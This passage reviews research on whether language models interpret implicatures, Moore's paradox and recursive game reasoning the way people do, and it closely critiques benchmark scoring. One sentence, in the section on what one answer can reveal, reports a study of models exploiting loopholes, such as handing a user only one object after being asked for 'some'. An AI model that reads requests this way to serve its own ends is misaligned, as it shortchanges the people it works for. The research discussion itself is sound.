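The best models recognised scalar and discourse implicatures about as often as people did. On the two-line dialogues, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that writes a reasoning trace, recognised 81% of implicatures and people recognised 91%. On the natural conversations, the model's score fell to 44% and people's to 78%. Among the largest models of each family, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did better than guessing on these conversations. Models still did worse than people when they also had to notice the cancellation. Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 32B Thinking updated correctly on 76% of the two-line dialogues and 40% of the natural conversations, compared with 90% and 72% for people.

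However, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues judged people and models by slightly different standards. They rescaled each person's ratings around that person's average, and counted an implicature as recognised if its rescaled ratings averaged above zero. Half of the items each person rated included a remark cancelling the implicature, which lowered the average and made it easier for ratings of the other half to exceed it. A model had to give the implicature more than half the probability to count as recognising it.

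Another problem with the GPT models' cancellation scores is that the researchers estimated these models' probabilities from ten sampled answers per question. If all ten answers are "False" before the cancelling remark, the estimate is already zero and can't fall, so the item counts as a missed cancellation. This probably explains why GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 36% for cancellation in the natural conversations, below many much smaller models. It recognised 22 of those 50 implicatures and lowered its probability for 17 of the 22 after the speaker cancelled them. People recognised 39 and revised 36 of them.

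### Right answers without the remark

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also ran the recognition test without the remark or its context. They asked each model only to judge, from what it already knew, whether the interpretation was true. The table shows the percentage of implicatures that two models accepted with and without the remark.

| Type of implicature | People | GPT-5.4 Thinking, with remark | GPT-5.4 Thinking, without | Llama 3.3 70B, with remark | Llama 3.3 70B, without |
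|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 100 | 83 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Discourse | 90 | 84 | 45 | 94 | 71 |
| Two-line dialogue | 91 | 81 | 44 | 77 | 88 |
| Natural conversation | 78 | 44 | 20 | 60 | 64 |

Llama got every scalar item right without being shown what anyone had said. This was possible because the interpretations in that part of the test were statements like "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", and most claims of that form are true whoever is speaking. On the two-line dialogues, Llama did better without the dialogue than with it, so its 77% score is poor evidence that it inferred what the speaker meant. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 37 points lower on the same items without the dialogue, so it must have been using what the speakers said.

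A more basic flaw in the recognition test is that the right answer is always "True", so a bias towards "True" or "False" will raise or lower a model's score however it interprets the remark. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, preferred "False" every time and so scored 0%. It scored 100% on a separate test of whether models keep their answer after an irrelevant remark. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues take the generally high scores on that second test as evidence that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them, but a model that always gives the same answer would also pass.

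How much of this applies to older scores depends on the benchmark. Ruis and colleagues checked for wording that might give away their answers and found none, and their correct answers include both "yes" and "no". Models trained only to predict text had presumably learned plenty about parties and work but still scored only about 60%, so background knowledge alone can't easily explain GPT-4's 82%. Tests that ask a model to approve a plausible interpretation, or that use only "some" and "all", are easier to pass without interpreting the remark. These tests are better judged by how far the score falls when the model can't see the remark, because a high score that doesn't fall is uninformative.

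### Measuring probabilities or asking questions

"Some" is an odd word to test models on because it so reliably suggests "not all". People are much less likely to infer "the soup is not hot" from "the soup is warm". Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. Testing whether a model reproduces it is more demanding than testing "some" alone, because a model that has learned a blanket rule that weak words exclude strong ones will draw every such inference equally often.

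Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 60 pairs of words, such as "good" and "excellent", in 100 sentences each, and measured the models' preferences in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities a model gives to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". In the prompted method, Cho asked the model either to say whether it can conclude from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent, or to choose between the two conclusions.

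Models nearly always looked more pragmatic when Cho asked them a question than when Cho compared probabilities. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes negative. The models were small and fairly old. They were Flan-T5 and versions of Qwen2 with up to 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The results are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, and stronger evidence about the measures.

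A model can score low on the direct method even if it recovers the implicature. "The movie is not excellent" is a word longer than "The movie is excellent", and longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. The direct method also measures what people are likely to write next, which can differ from what a reader would infer. For example, someone who has called a film good may go on to call it excellent.

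High prompted scores are also hard to interpret. When the Qwen2 models had to choose between two conclusions, several scored almost perfectly. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt, they treated all 60 word pairs almost identically, unlike people. The pragmatic sentence was always option 1 in these prompts, so a model that always answered "1" would have produced the same result. When the same models judged one sentence at a time, most distinguished between pairs.

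### How thinking makes "some" and "or" more literal

After seeing the remark, GPT-5.4 Thinking accepted "some but not all" less often in ImplicatureX, and the version without a reasoning trace accepted it slightly more often. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure how a reasoning trace affects a model's interpretation. They call writing the trace "thinking", as developers do.

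Theories of human conversation make opposite predictions about the effect of more thinking. According to relevance theory, drawing an implicature takes effort, so more thinking should produce more implicatures. The linguist Stephen Levinson argued that listeners draw an implicature like "not all" by default and cancel it if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it, so more thinking could produce fewer. Some human evidence favours the effort account. Adults who reject the sentence "Some elephants are mammals" take longer than those who accept it, and people reject it less often under time pressure, though other experiments have cast doubt on this explanation.

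A language model, unlike a person, can be made to answer the same question afresh with a different amount of thought. Kou and colleagues kept each model's parameters fixed and varied only the amount of thinking, from none (or the lowest setting) to an amount set by the model itself. They tested 40 open models, which anyone can download, and seven closed ones. In a typical question, a speaker says, "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must answer whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "No" is the literal one.

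With more thinking, 30 of the 40 open models became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Four moved the other way, five showed no significant change, and one shifted in only one answer format. GPT-5 also became more literal. The table shows how much thinking changed the share of pragmatic answers from seven models, in percentage points, and the last column shows the change in accuracy on indirect answers like Juan's.

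| Model | "Some", yes/no question | "Or", yes/no question | "Some", three options | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −31.4 | +26.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −1.1 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | not tested | +10.0 |
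| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | +2.5 |

Most of the gains in the last column are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but other tests also suggest that thinking helps. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on a second set of indirect answers and by 22.2 points on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "She stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. Kou and colleagues gave 14 models two further sets, one of indirect answers and one of presuppositions, and none got significantly worse on either.

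The split roughly follows Grice's distinction between generalized implicatures, like "not all", and particularized ones, like Juan's. Thinking might affect them differently because "I have to work" doesn't literally answer Esther's question, so a model that thinks for longer still has to infer the answer. "Some", however, makes sense when read literally, and a model that checks what strictly follows from the sentence will find that reading.

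Levinson's account fits these results better than the effort account, though not in every detail. Kou and colleagues had preregistered a test that averaged over "some", "or" and modal verbs. The results did not meet one of the test's criteria because Qwen3-14B showed no overall change. Results for modal verbs were inconsistent, and some models interpreted them more pragmatically with thinking.

Kou and colleagues also reran ImplicatureX with Qwen3-8B. Thinking lowered the model's recognition of scalar implicatures from 100% to 65.2% but raised its recognition of their cancellations from 46.4% to 94.2%. A benchmark that scored only recognition of implicatures would have shown a decline in ability.

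### Exceptions and answer formats

Thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more pragmatic about "some" by 21.2 points, which appears to contradict the main finding, but Kou and colleagues traced much of the difference to a growing tendency to answer "Yes". With more thinking, the model said "Yes" more often even when they had deleted the speaker's sentence from the question. In the format with three options, it became slightly more literal. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a small shift towards the pragmatic answer that remained when the question was reversed, though it was flat with three options. Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 also became more pragmatic, but Kou and colleagues tested them only with yes/no questions, so nobody knows whether they shared Claude Sonnet's tendency.

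Qwen3-8B seems to have drifted towards answering "No", which can distort results in the other direction. When the researchers reworded the question so that "No" was the pragmatic answer, thinking made this model 22.7 points more pragmatic. Some of its apparent shift towards the literal meaning must therefore come from the answer format.

The version with three options doesn't limit answers to "yes" and "no", but it asks whether the second sentence must be true if the first is, which sounds like a logic exercise and so invites a literal answer. The most convincing cases are models that behaved the same way however the question was asked. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, became more literal on the original question and 31.7 points more literal on the reversed one. GPT-5 became more literal even though its general tendency to say "Yes" had grown, which should have made it look more pragmatic.

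### Where the interpretation changes

To find out when models change their answer, Kou and colleagues cut each reasoning trace short at a series of points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and dropped to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In about two thirds of the traces, the model gave the pragmatic answer at some early point and the literal answer at the end. In almost all the others, it gave the literal answer throughout.

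These figures come from yes/no questions, so Qwen3-8B's drift toward "No" may have made the final drop larger. Other models followed a similar path. Qwen3-32B showed the later fall but not the early rise. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 35.9% to 57.1% after 32 tokens and then fell to zero, although many of its shortened traces produced no usable answer.

The wording of the traces is a poor guide to why the model's answer changes. In one trace that the paper prints, Qwen3 considers whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts, and writes that the sentence is "technically correct because it's a subset". Such wording came before the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces in which the answer changed, and it was at least as common in traces in which the answer didn't change. Cutting a trace short also interferes with it, so the early answers show what the model does with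 a partial trace and may not reflect an answer it had already reached at that point.

A small additional experiment gives better evidence that the content of the trace matters. When Kou and colleagues started Qwen3.5-9B's trace with one fixed sentence about what the speaker intended to convey, its rate of pragmatic answers to "some" rose from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly higher than without any thinking. A sentence of the same length about reasoning carefully raised the rate only to 11.5%, and one about strict entailment to 5.1%. The model could still draw the implicature after a long trace, but it rarely did so without an added sentence, so its literal answers look more like a disposition than a lack of ability.

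Training helps determine whether a model interprets "some" pragmatically. Kou and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training, by measuring how each version interpreted the word before any thinking. The version trained only to predict text gave the pragmatic answer 75.6% of the time. The rate fell to 39.7% after that version was trained on reasoning traces, but was 78.2% when it was instead trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

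Other models changed at other stages. Tülu-3's rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% when developers trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. A small Qwen model's rate rose from 41.0% to 85.9% when it learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1. These comparisons can't identify which part of a training stage caused the change, but they show that two models may interpret "some" differently because of how their developers trained them, even if neither is better at working out what speakers mean.

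### Adjusting to what the speaker knew

None of the tests so far requires a model to consider that the speaker's knowledge may be limited. People had to do so in the earlier experiment with letters and checks, which *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) reports in full. In it, Laura has received three letters, and such letters almost always contain checks. She says on the phone how many she has looked at, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Fifty participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks according to how confident they were in each.

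Participants bet much less on three checks than on two only when Laura had looked at all three letters. This comparison excludes cases in which participants doubted what Laura said she knew.

The RSA framework explains the difference with a speaker who has to average over what might be true:

$$P_S(u \mid o) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u)\Big)$$

Here $o$ is what the speaker has observed, and $P(s \mid o)$ is how likely she considers each state after observing it. Suppose Laura has opened two of three letters and found a check in both. If she said "all" and the third letter was empty, $L_0$ would have given the true state a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a small chance of this rules "all" out. She will say "some" whether or not the third letter contains a check, and a listener who knows this learns nothing about that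 letter from her choice of word.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and every number of checks is equally likely beforehand, a literal listener who hears "some" gives three checks a probability of 1/3. If Laura has opened all the letters, the pragmatic listener lowers this to 1/9, because she would probably have said "all" if there were three. If she has opened only two, the probability is 3/8, and "some" no longer implies "not all".

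Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios of this kind for language models. Annotators reviewed 24 of them and judged "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and acceptable whenever the speaker hadn't. The researchers then measured how much more often a model gave the pragmatic answer when the speaker was knowledgeable than when the speaker wasn't. A model that linked "some" to "not all" regardless of what the speaker knew would show no gap, and one that adjusted perfectly would show a gap of 100 points.

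Most models made little use of what the speaker knew. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 4.2 points with thinking, and the gaps for the Qwen3 and OLMo models were generally close to zero. This may be partly because they answered literally. In a separate run, Qwen3-32B took "some" to mean "not all" only 15.4% of the time after thinking, and a model that rarely draws an implicature has few chances to adjust it to what the speaker knows.

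The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which had a gap of 84.0 points at its lowest thinking setting. A fixed link between two words could not produce that gap, which is the strongest sign in any of these listener tests that a model's interpretation can depend on the speaker's situation. The gap shrank to 62.5 points at the highest setting. If the model were using its trace to work out what the speaker could have known, more thinking should have widened the gap or left it unchanged.

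It is unclear how gpt-oss-120b does this with so little thinking. The model may do something like Goodman and Stuhlmüller's calculation without writing it down, or it may have learned a more specific association. The 84-point gap was measured on only one model and a small set of scenarios.

### What one answer can reveal

A literal answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Kou and colleagues point out that an assistant with thinking switched on more often takes "some of the tests failed" to leave open that all of them did. The manager in the earlier example reached the same interpretation once he was certain that the engineer had an agenda. He had thought about her motives more than a trusting listener would, but an experimenter who saw only his answer would have judged him literal-minded. A literal interpretation can also serve the listener's own ends. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and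 Exploit Loopholes* (2025) examines loopholes of this kind, such as when a model instructed to keep as many objects as possible hands over just one to a user who asked for "some".

It is equally hard to tell how a model reached a pragmatic answer. The earliest version of OLMo-3 usually took "some" to imply "not all", without writing out any reasoning or being trained in conversation. Hu and colleagues suggest how a model might learn even less conventional implicatures from text. For example, a character may say that a room is cold shortly before someone closes the window. A model that has read many such scenes could learn what follows the remark without representing what the speaker wanted. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) observes that models have shown pragmatic behaviour mainly in cases where researchers don't expect it to require inferences about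 mental states.

Researchers could vary the speaker's motives as well as their knowledge, to see whether suspicion weakens the implicature for a model as it did for the manager. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation* proposes testing whether a model's skill at, for example, interpreting irony predicts its skill at working out that someone holds a false belief. If the two skills are correlated in people but not in models, the models probably interpret irony in a different way than people do.

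## Whether a model as listener follows itself as speaker

How a model interprets a remark doesn't reveal whether it considered the speaker. Its expectations about speakers provide a check, because a pragmatic listener in the RSA framework works out what words imply from how a speaker would choose them. If two states, $s$ and $s'$, were equally likely before the speaker said $u$, then

$$\frac{P_{L_1}(s \mid u)}{P_{L_1}(s' \mid u)} = \frac{P_{S_1}(u \mid s)}{P_{S_1}(u \mid s')}$$

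In the game with the coloured shapes, the speaker $S_1$ says "blue" half the time for the blue square and a third of the time for the blue circle, so the listener $L_1$ favours the square by three to two. An experimenter can ask a language model what a speaker would say in each situation, calculate how a listener who relied on those answers would interpret the words, and compare the result with the model's own interpretation. This consistency test doesn't require deciding which interpretation is correct, so a model with unrealistic expectations about how people talk would pass as long as it used the same expectations in both roles.

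### How people do on the test

Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, propose that people use one model of their conversational partner both to interpret words and to choose them. Some evidence supports a link between the two. In Kreiss and Degen's *Production Expectations Modulate Contrastive Inference*, pairs of people described objects to each other, and a separate group guessed the object from an unfinished instruction such as "Click on the yellow". Speakers usually mention a banana's colour when there is a second banana of another colour, and rarely mention the colour of a lone corncob, so "yellow" should suggest the banana. This preference should be weaker if a yellow strawberry replaces the corncob, because people tend to mention an unusual colour even when there is only one strawberry. The speakers' habits predicted the other group's choices, although this doesn't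 show that any one listener consulted their own habits.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Speak before you listen*, had the same 120 people act as both speaker and listener. A typical display contained a blue boot, a blue fish and a green boot, and the speaker could use one word. Participants who spoke first said "boot" for the blue boot 58% of the time and for the green boot 26% of the time. A listener who expected these rates and had no prior preference between the boots would choose the blue one 69% of the time on hearing "boot". As listeners, these participants reliably preferred the blue boot, and those who were more informative as speakers were also more pragmatic as listeners. Participants who listened first showed neither pattern. People apparently don't always use what they know about speaking when they listen, at least in such an artificial game.

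Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020) found that in ordinary conversation tasks, people give their own perspective more weight than their partner's when speaking, and their partner's more weight when listening. A language model that fails the consistency test may therefore be no less consistent than a person.

### A sentence that can be true but not asserted

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The two halves don't contradict each other, since it can be raining without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. Someone who reads the first half aloud from a page isn't asserting it, so they can add the second half without sounding odd.

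Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences, each with and without a reasoning trace. The models were four versions of Qwen3.5, four of K2-Horizon, three of Google's Gemma 4, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers picked 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings. The ending "but I don't believe that" produced a Moorean sentence, "but that's okay" produced a coherent one, and "but it isn't" produced a contradiction. They asked each model whether a speaker called Robin made sense.

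Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean sentences less often and contradictions least often. *Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) found the same order among people in six experiments with 600 participants. Rewording the Moorean sentences didn't make any of the four model families accept them more often.

Zheng and colleagues then kept Robin's words the same but changed the situation. A teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. The sentence on Robin's worksheet is "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table shows how many percentage points this setting added to acceptance, compared with one in which Robin was simply making a comment.

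| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, its first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting didn't make the models much more lenient in general, so they must have been responding to the difference between reading a sentence and asserting it. This rules out the simplest explanation, that they had memorised that a certain string of words is bad. They could still have learned about the exception from philosophers, who have long discussed it along with the paradox.

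### Asking one model for both sides

To find out whether the models' judgements came from reasoning about Robin, Zheng and colleagues needed a list of situations she might be in. For each proposition, they took four sentences: one saying it is true, one saying it is false, one saying Robin doesn't know, and the Moorean sentence. They asked all 12 models why Robin might say each one, which produced about 10,500 suggestions per sentence. With another model's help, they sorted these into 12 states, each specifying the facts, Robin's evidence, her belief and what she was doing with her words.

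They then used separate prompts for the three parts of the RSA framework:

- For $L_0$, the model said whether each sentence was true in each state.
- For $S_1$, it rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of the four sentences in a given state.
- For $L_1$, it read one sentence and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each of the 12 states was.

The researchers turned the ratings into probabilities and averaged them over 50 propositions.

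The usual $S_1$ can't explain the paradox, because it may say anything true. If the gate is closed and Robin has no idea whether it is, the Moorean sentence is true, and $S_1$ could say it. Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced literal truth with a rule, $A(s,u)$, which is 1 if Robin may say $u$ in state $s$ and 0 if she may not. With equally likely states, the speaker becomes

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \frac{A(s,u)}{\sum_{s'} [\![u]\!](s')}$$

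The denominator counts the states in which $u$ is true, so the speaker still prefers informative sentences. One version of the rule lets Robin assert only what she believes, and another only what her evidence justifies. They differ when Robin has seen that the gate is closed but believes it is open because she can't shake the feeling that it is. The evidence rule then allows her to say "The gate is closed, but I don't believe it", while the belief rule has her say that it isn't closed. As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models followed the belief rule more closely, while the K2 models with reasoning fitted both rules equally well.

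A listener who relied on the belief rule would conclude that a Moorean sentence did not come from this Robin. To check for such mismatches, the researchers reduced each probability to a yes or a no. Write $\hat{S}(s)=1$ if the model as speaker would have Robin say the Moorean sentence in state $s$, and $\hat{L}(s)=1$ if the model as listener considers $s$ possible after hearing it. The two error rates are

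$$\text{FP} = \frac{|\{s : \hat{S}(s)=0,\ \hat{L}(s)=1\}|}{|\{s : \hat{S}(s)=0\}|}, \qquad \text{FN} = \frac{|\{s : \hat{S}(s)=1,\ \hat{L}(s)=0\}|}{|\{s : \hat{S}(s)=1\}|}$$

A false positive is a state that the model accepts as a listener, although as a speaker it would not use the sentence there. A false negative is a state that the model rejects as a listener, although as a speaker it would use the sentence there.

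Without reasoning, the average false positive rate ranged from 0.02 to 0.34 across the four families. With reasoning, it rose in every family, to between 0.27 and 0.58. False negative rates changed by at most 0.11. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and setting were fully consistent: Qwen3.5-4B and K2-Horizon-7B without reasoning, and the 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon in both settings. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B's false positive rate rose from 0 to 0.67. Most of the false positives came from states in which Robin disbelieves something true, such as the one in which she can't shake her feeling about the gate.

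### How much the mismatch shows

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what speakers may assert. The mismatch between listener and speaker is real, but the yes-or-no scoring probably exaggerates it. People hardly ever say Moorean sentences, so a listener who hears one must choose among unlikely explanations. A state in which the speaker would say the sentence 10% of the time may be one of the better ones.

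Claude Haiku 5.5's published ratings illustrate this. In the table, the second column is the probability Haiku gave, as a speaker, that Robin would say the Moorean sentence in each state. The third is calculated from the second with Bayes' rule, assuming all 12 states were equally likely. The last is the probability Haiku gave each state as a listener.

| Robin's situation | Robin says it | Listener this implies | Haiku as listener |
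|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the gate is closed | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Knows the gate is open | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gate closed; no evidence, no view | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gate closed; mixed evidence, no view | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gate closed; distrusts a sign saying so, no view | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Saw it closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Saw it closed, but believes it is open anyway | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
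| Mixed evidence; thinks "closed" likelier, believes it is open | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Mixed evidence; thinks "open" likelier, believes it is open | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Reads aloud notes that she disbelieves | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Knows it is closed; teases a worried friend | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Knows it is closed; says the wrong sentence from exhaustion | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Haiku as a listener differs from what its probabilities as a speaker imply. It gives too much weight to irrational disbelief and too little to teasing, reading aloud and slips of the tongue. But for the state in which Robin saw the gate closed and believes it is open anyway, its probability of 0.15 is close to the 0.13 that its speaker implies. Zheng and colleagues treat Haiku's speaker as ruling out the sentence in that state. They set each model's threshold at the highest probability it gave to a plainly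 wrong sentence in two easy states. For Haiku this was 0.14, for Robin saying that she didn't know when she did, so a probability of 0.10 counted as "never".

Other mismatches don't depend on the threshold. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B as a speaker gave zero probability that Robin would say the sentence to tease her friend, but as a listener it gave that explanation a probability of 0.10. The false negatives are harder to interpret because the researchers tested them with a different question, whether the sentence made sense in a given situation. A listener can expect an exhausted person to misspeak and still say that the sentence makes no sense.

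The reasoning traces support the conclusion more directly. Another model sorted the steps in 1,741 traces into 13 types. When the models saw the sentence without any context, they stated a rule in 70% of the traces, by naming Moore's paradox or noting that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. In the tests of rewording and reading aloud, the Qwen and Haiku models named Moore in more than 89% of their traces. Haiku also cited the rule in every trace about the Robin who can't shake her feeling, and rejected her sentence on that basis about half the time. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert.

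Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these traces may not reflect the computation behind the answers, and Haiku's are only summaries. A model that knows a puzzle by a famous name also has less need to work it out, so reciting the rule here doesn't imply that models recite rules when they interpret everyday remarks. The models were small or mid-sized, and larger ones may behave differently.

The study has no human baseline either. Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández attribute the oddity of Moorean sentences to mindreading, but their participants only judged how acceptable the sentences were. Nobody seems to have asked the same people both what Robin would say in each state and which state she was in. The boot experiment suggests people's answers wouldn't match perfectly.

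### Judging a sentence and writing one

In the Moore's paradox study, the models predicted what Robin would say but never had to speak themselves. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared what 14 models wrote with how they judged writing, using three tasks:

- **False presuppositions.** A question such as "How old is the current king of France?" takes for granted something false. The speaker should reject the assumption, and the judge labels whether an answer accepted it, rejected it or was unclear. Only three models took part, with questions about politics in German.
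- **Determiners.** In short German stories, the speaker fills a gap with one of two words, such as "a" or "the". The judge says whether a completed sentence is appropriate. For example, people normally say "the sun", because "a sun" suggests that there are others.
- **Deduction.** The speaker completes a conclusion with a colour so that it follows from some statements. The judge says whether a completed conclusion follows.

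The deduction task tests logic and requires no assumptions about a reader, so it has little bearing on pragmatics.

Most of the models did better as judges than as speakers in the first two tasks. Sieker and Zarrieß also asked whether a model that judged a particular item correctly was more likely to produce the right answer for it. They measured this with the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{speaker correct} \mid \text{judge correct}) - P(\text{speaker correct} \mid \text{judge wrong})$$

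| Task and model | Correct as judge (%) | Correct as speaker (%) | $\Delta$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions, first dataset: GPT-4o | 78 | 84 | +94.1 |
| False presuppositions, second dataset: GPT-4o | 63 | 38 | +56.0 |
| False presuppositions, second dataset: Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 21 | −17.2 |
| Determiners: Qwen3-14B | 98 | 42 | −7.7 |
| Determiners: OLMo-2-13B | 99 | 28 | −72.4 |
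| Determiners: GPT-4o | 92 | 67 | −35.6 |
| Determiners: GPT-5 | 86 | 100 | 0 |
| Determiners: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 100 | 0 |
| Deduction: GPT-4.1 | 41 | 69 | +47.7 |

Some of these differences mean very little. OLMo-2-13B misjudged only about 1% of the determiner items, so its −72.4 depends on a few items. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every gap correctly, which leaves no variation for their judgements to predict. In the deduction task, the researchers' program could parse only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements, so the model's score of 5% as a judge reflects its formatting more than its logic.

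The comparison on false presuppositions favours the judge because its prompt stated the false assumption, whereas the speaker had to notice the assumption without help and then decide to challenge it. If GPT-4o was marking its own answers, its large positive differences could also arise simply because it nearly always chose "rejected" as judge. It would then be right whenever it had rejected the assumption as speaker and wrong whenever it hadn't.

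The determiners are the best evidence of inconsistency. Where "the" was the right word, many models wrote "a" at least half the time but were almost always right when judging completed sentences, so they rejected sentences they would have written themselves. Where "a" was right, the gap between writing and judging largely disappeared, because these models tended to write "a" anyway. Sieker and Zarrieß therefore trace the problem to a tendency to write "a" even when the models could identify "the" as correct. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer had this tendency and made mistakes only when judging.

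People also understand more than they can produce. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a survey of more than 100,000 young children in which comprehension generally came before production. Language models are therefore not unusual in judging better than they write, and this gap is weak evidence about whether they model speakers. It is more informative to check whether a model's interpretations match its own choice of words, including when both are wrong.

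### Recursion on request

A mismatch between the two roles could mean that a model cannot reason about someone who is reasoning about it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested this ability with games. In one game, two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who names exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who names exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and names 70. A level-1 player expects this and names 68, a level-2 player names 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

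Each level has its own number, so researchers can tell from a player's number how deeply the player has reasoned. This isn't possible in every game they have used. In one bargaining game, level-0 and level-2 players make the same demand.

With constant steps, though, a model can subtract 2 repeatedly without thinking about anyone. Zhang and Sarkar also devised a game for five players in a ring, in which the right numbers for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that kept subtracting 3 would go wrong at level 4.

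In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the model had to play one level higher. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to work out the level from them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models knew the level, followed by the percentage when they saw the moves at the lowest of three noise settings.

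| Model | Number game | Auction | Demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

Given the level, three of the models usually reached the required depth, though Gemma became less reliable at levels 9 and 10. People in similar experiments reach about four levels at most. The ring game shows that the models weren't just extending a simple sequence.

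Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped one level short at every depth beyond 4, though each step it wrote out was usually a correct response to the one before. The prompts also changed beyond depth 4, from describing the opponent's thinking in words to naming a level, so Sonnet may have misread the label rather than been unable to reason more deeply.

The scoring partly explains the very low scores in the auction and the demand game, which look like failures to infer the opponent's level. The opponents' moves were noisy, but the answer counted as correct was the best reply to a noiseless opponent. In the demand game, two players claim shares of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. Under the formula Zhang and Sarkar used to generate the moves, a level-1 opponent claims 19 only about 41% of the time and usually claims less. Against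 this opponent, the "correct" reply of 18 would earn 5.9 on average, while 15 would earn 10.5.

The same problem affects the other games to different degrees. Against a level-1 opponent in the auction, the best bid is one higher than the bid that counted as correct. Between 77.5% and 89.5% of the models' bids were no more than one away from the target. At level 10 in the number game, models named 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 default. But 70 earns slightly more than 50 against that opponent's mix of moves, so a model that tried to earn as much as possible based on what it had seen would have lost marks.

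The prompt in this condition did not mention what the opponent might think. The share of reasoning traces in which a model wrote that the opponent was considering its choice ranged from 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65.7% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each model was more accurate in the trials where it wrote this. The relationship did not hold across models, since Sonnet wrote this least often but was the most accurate overall, at about 21% compared with 17% or 18% for the others.

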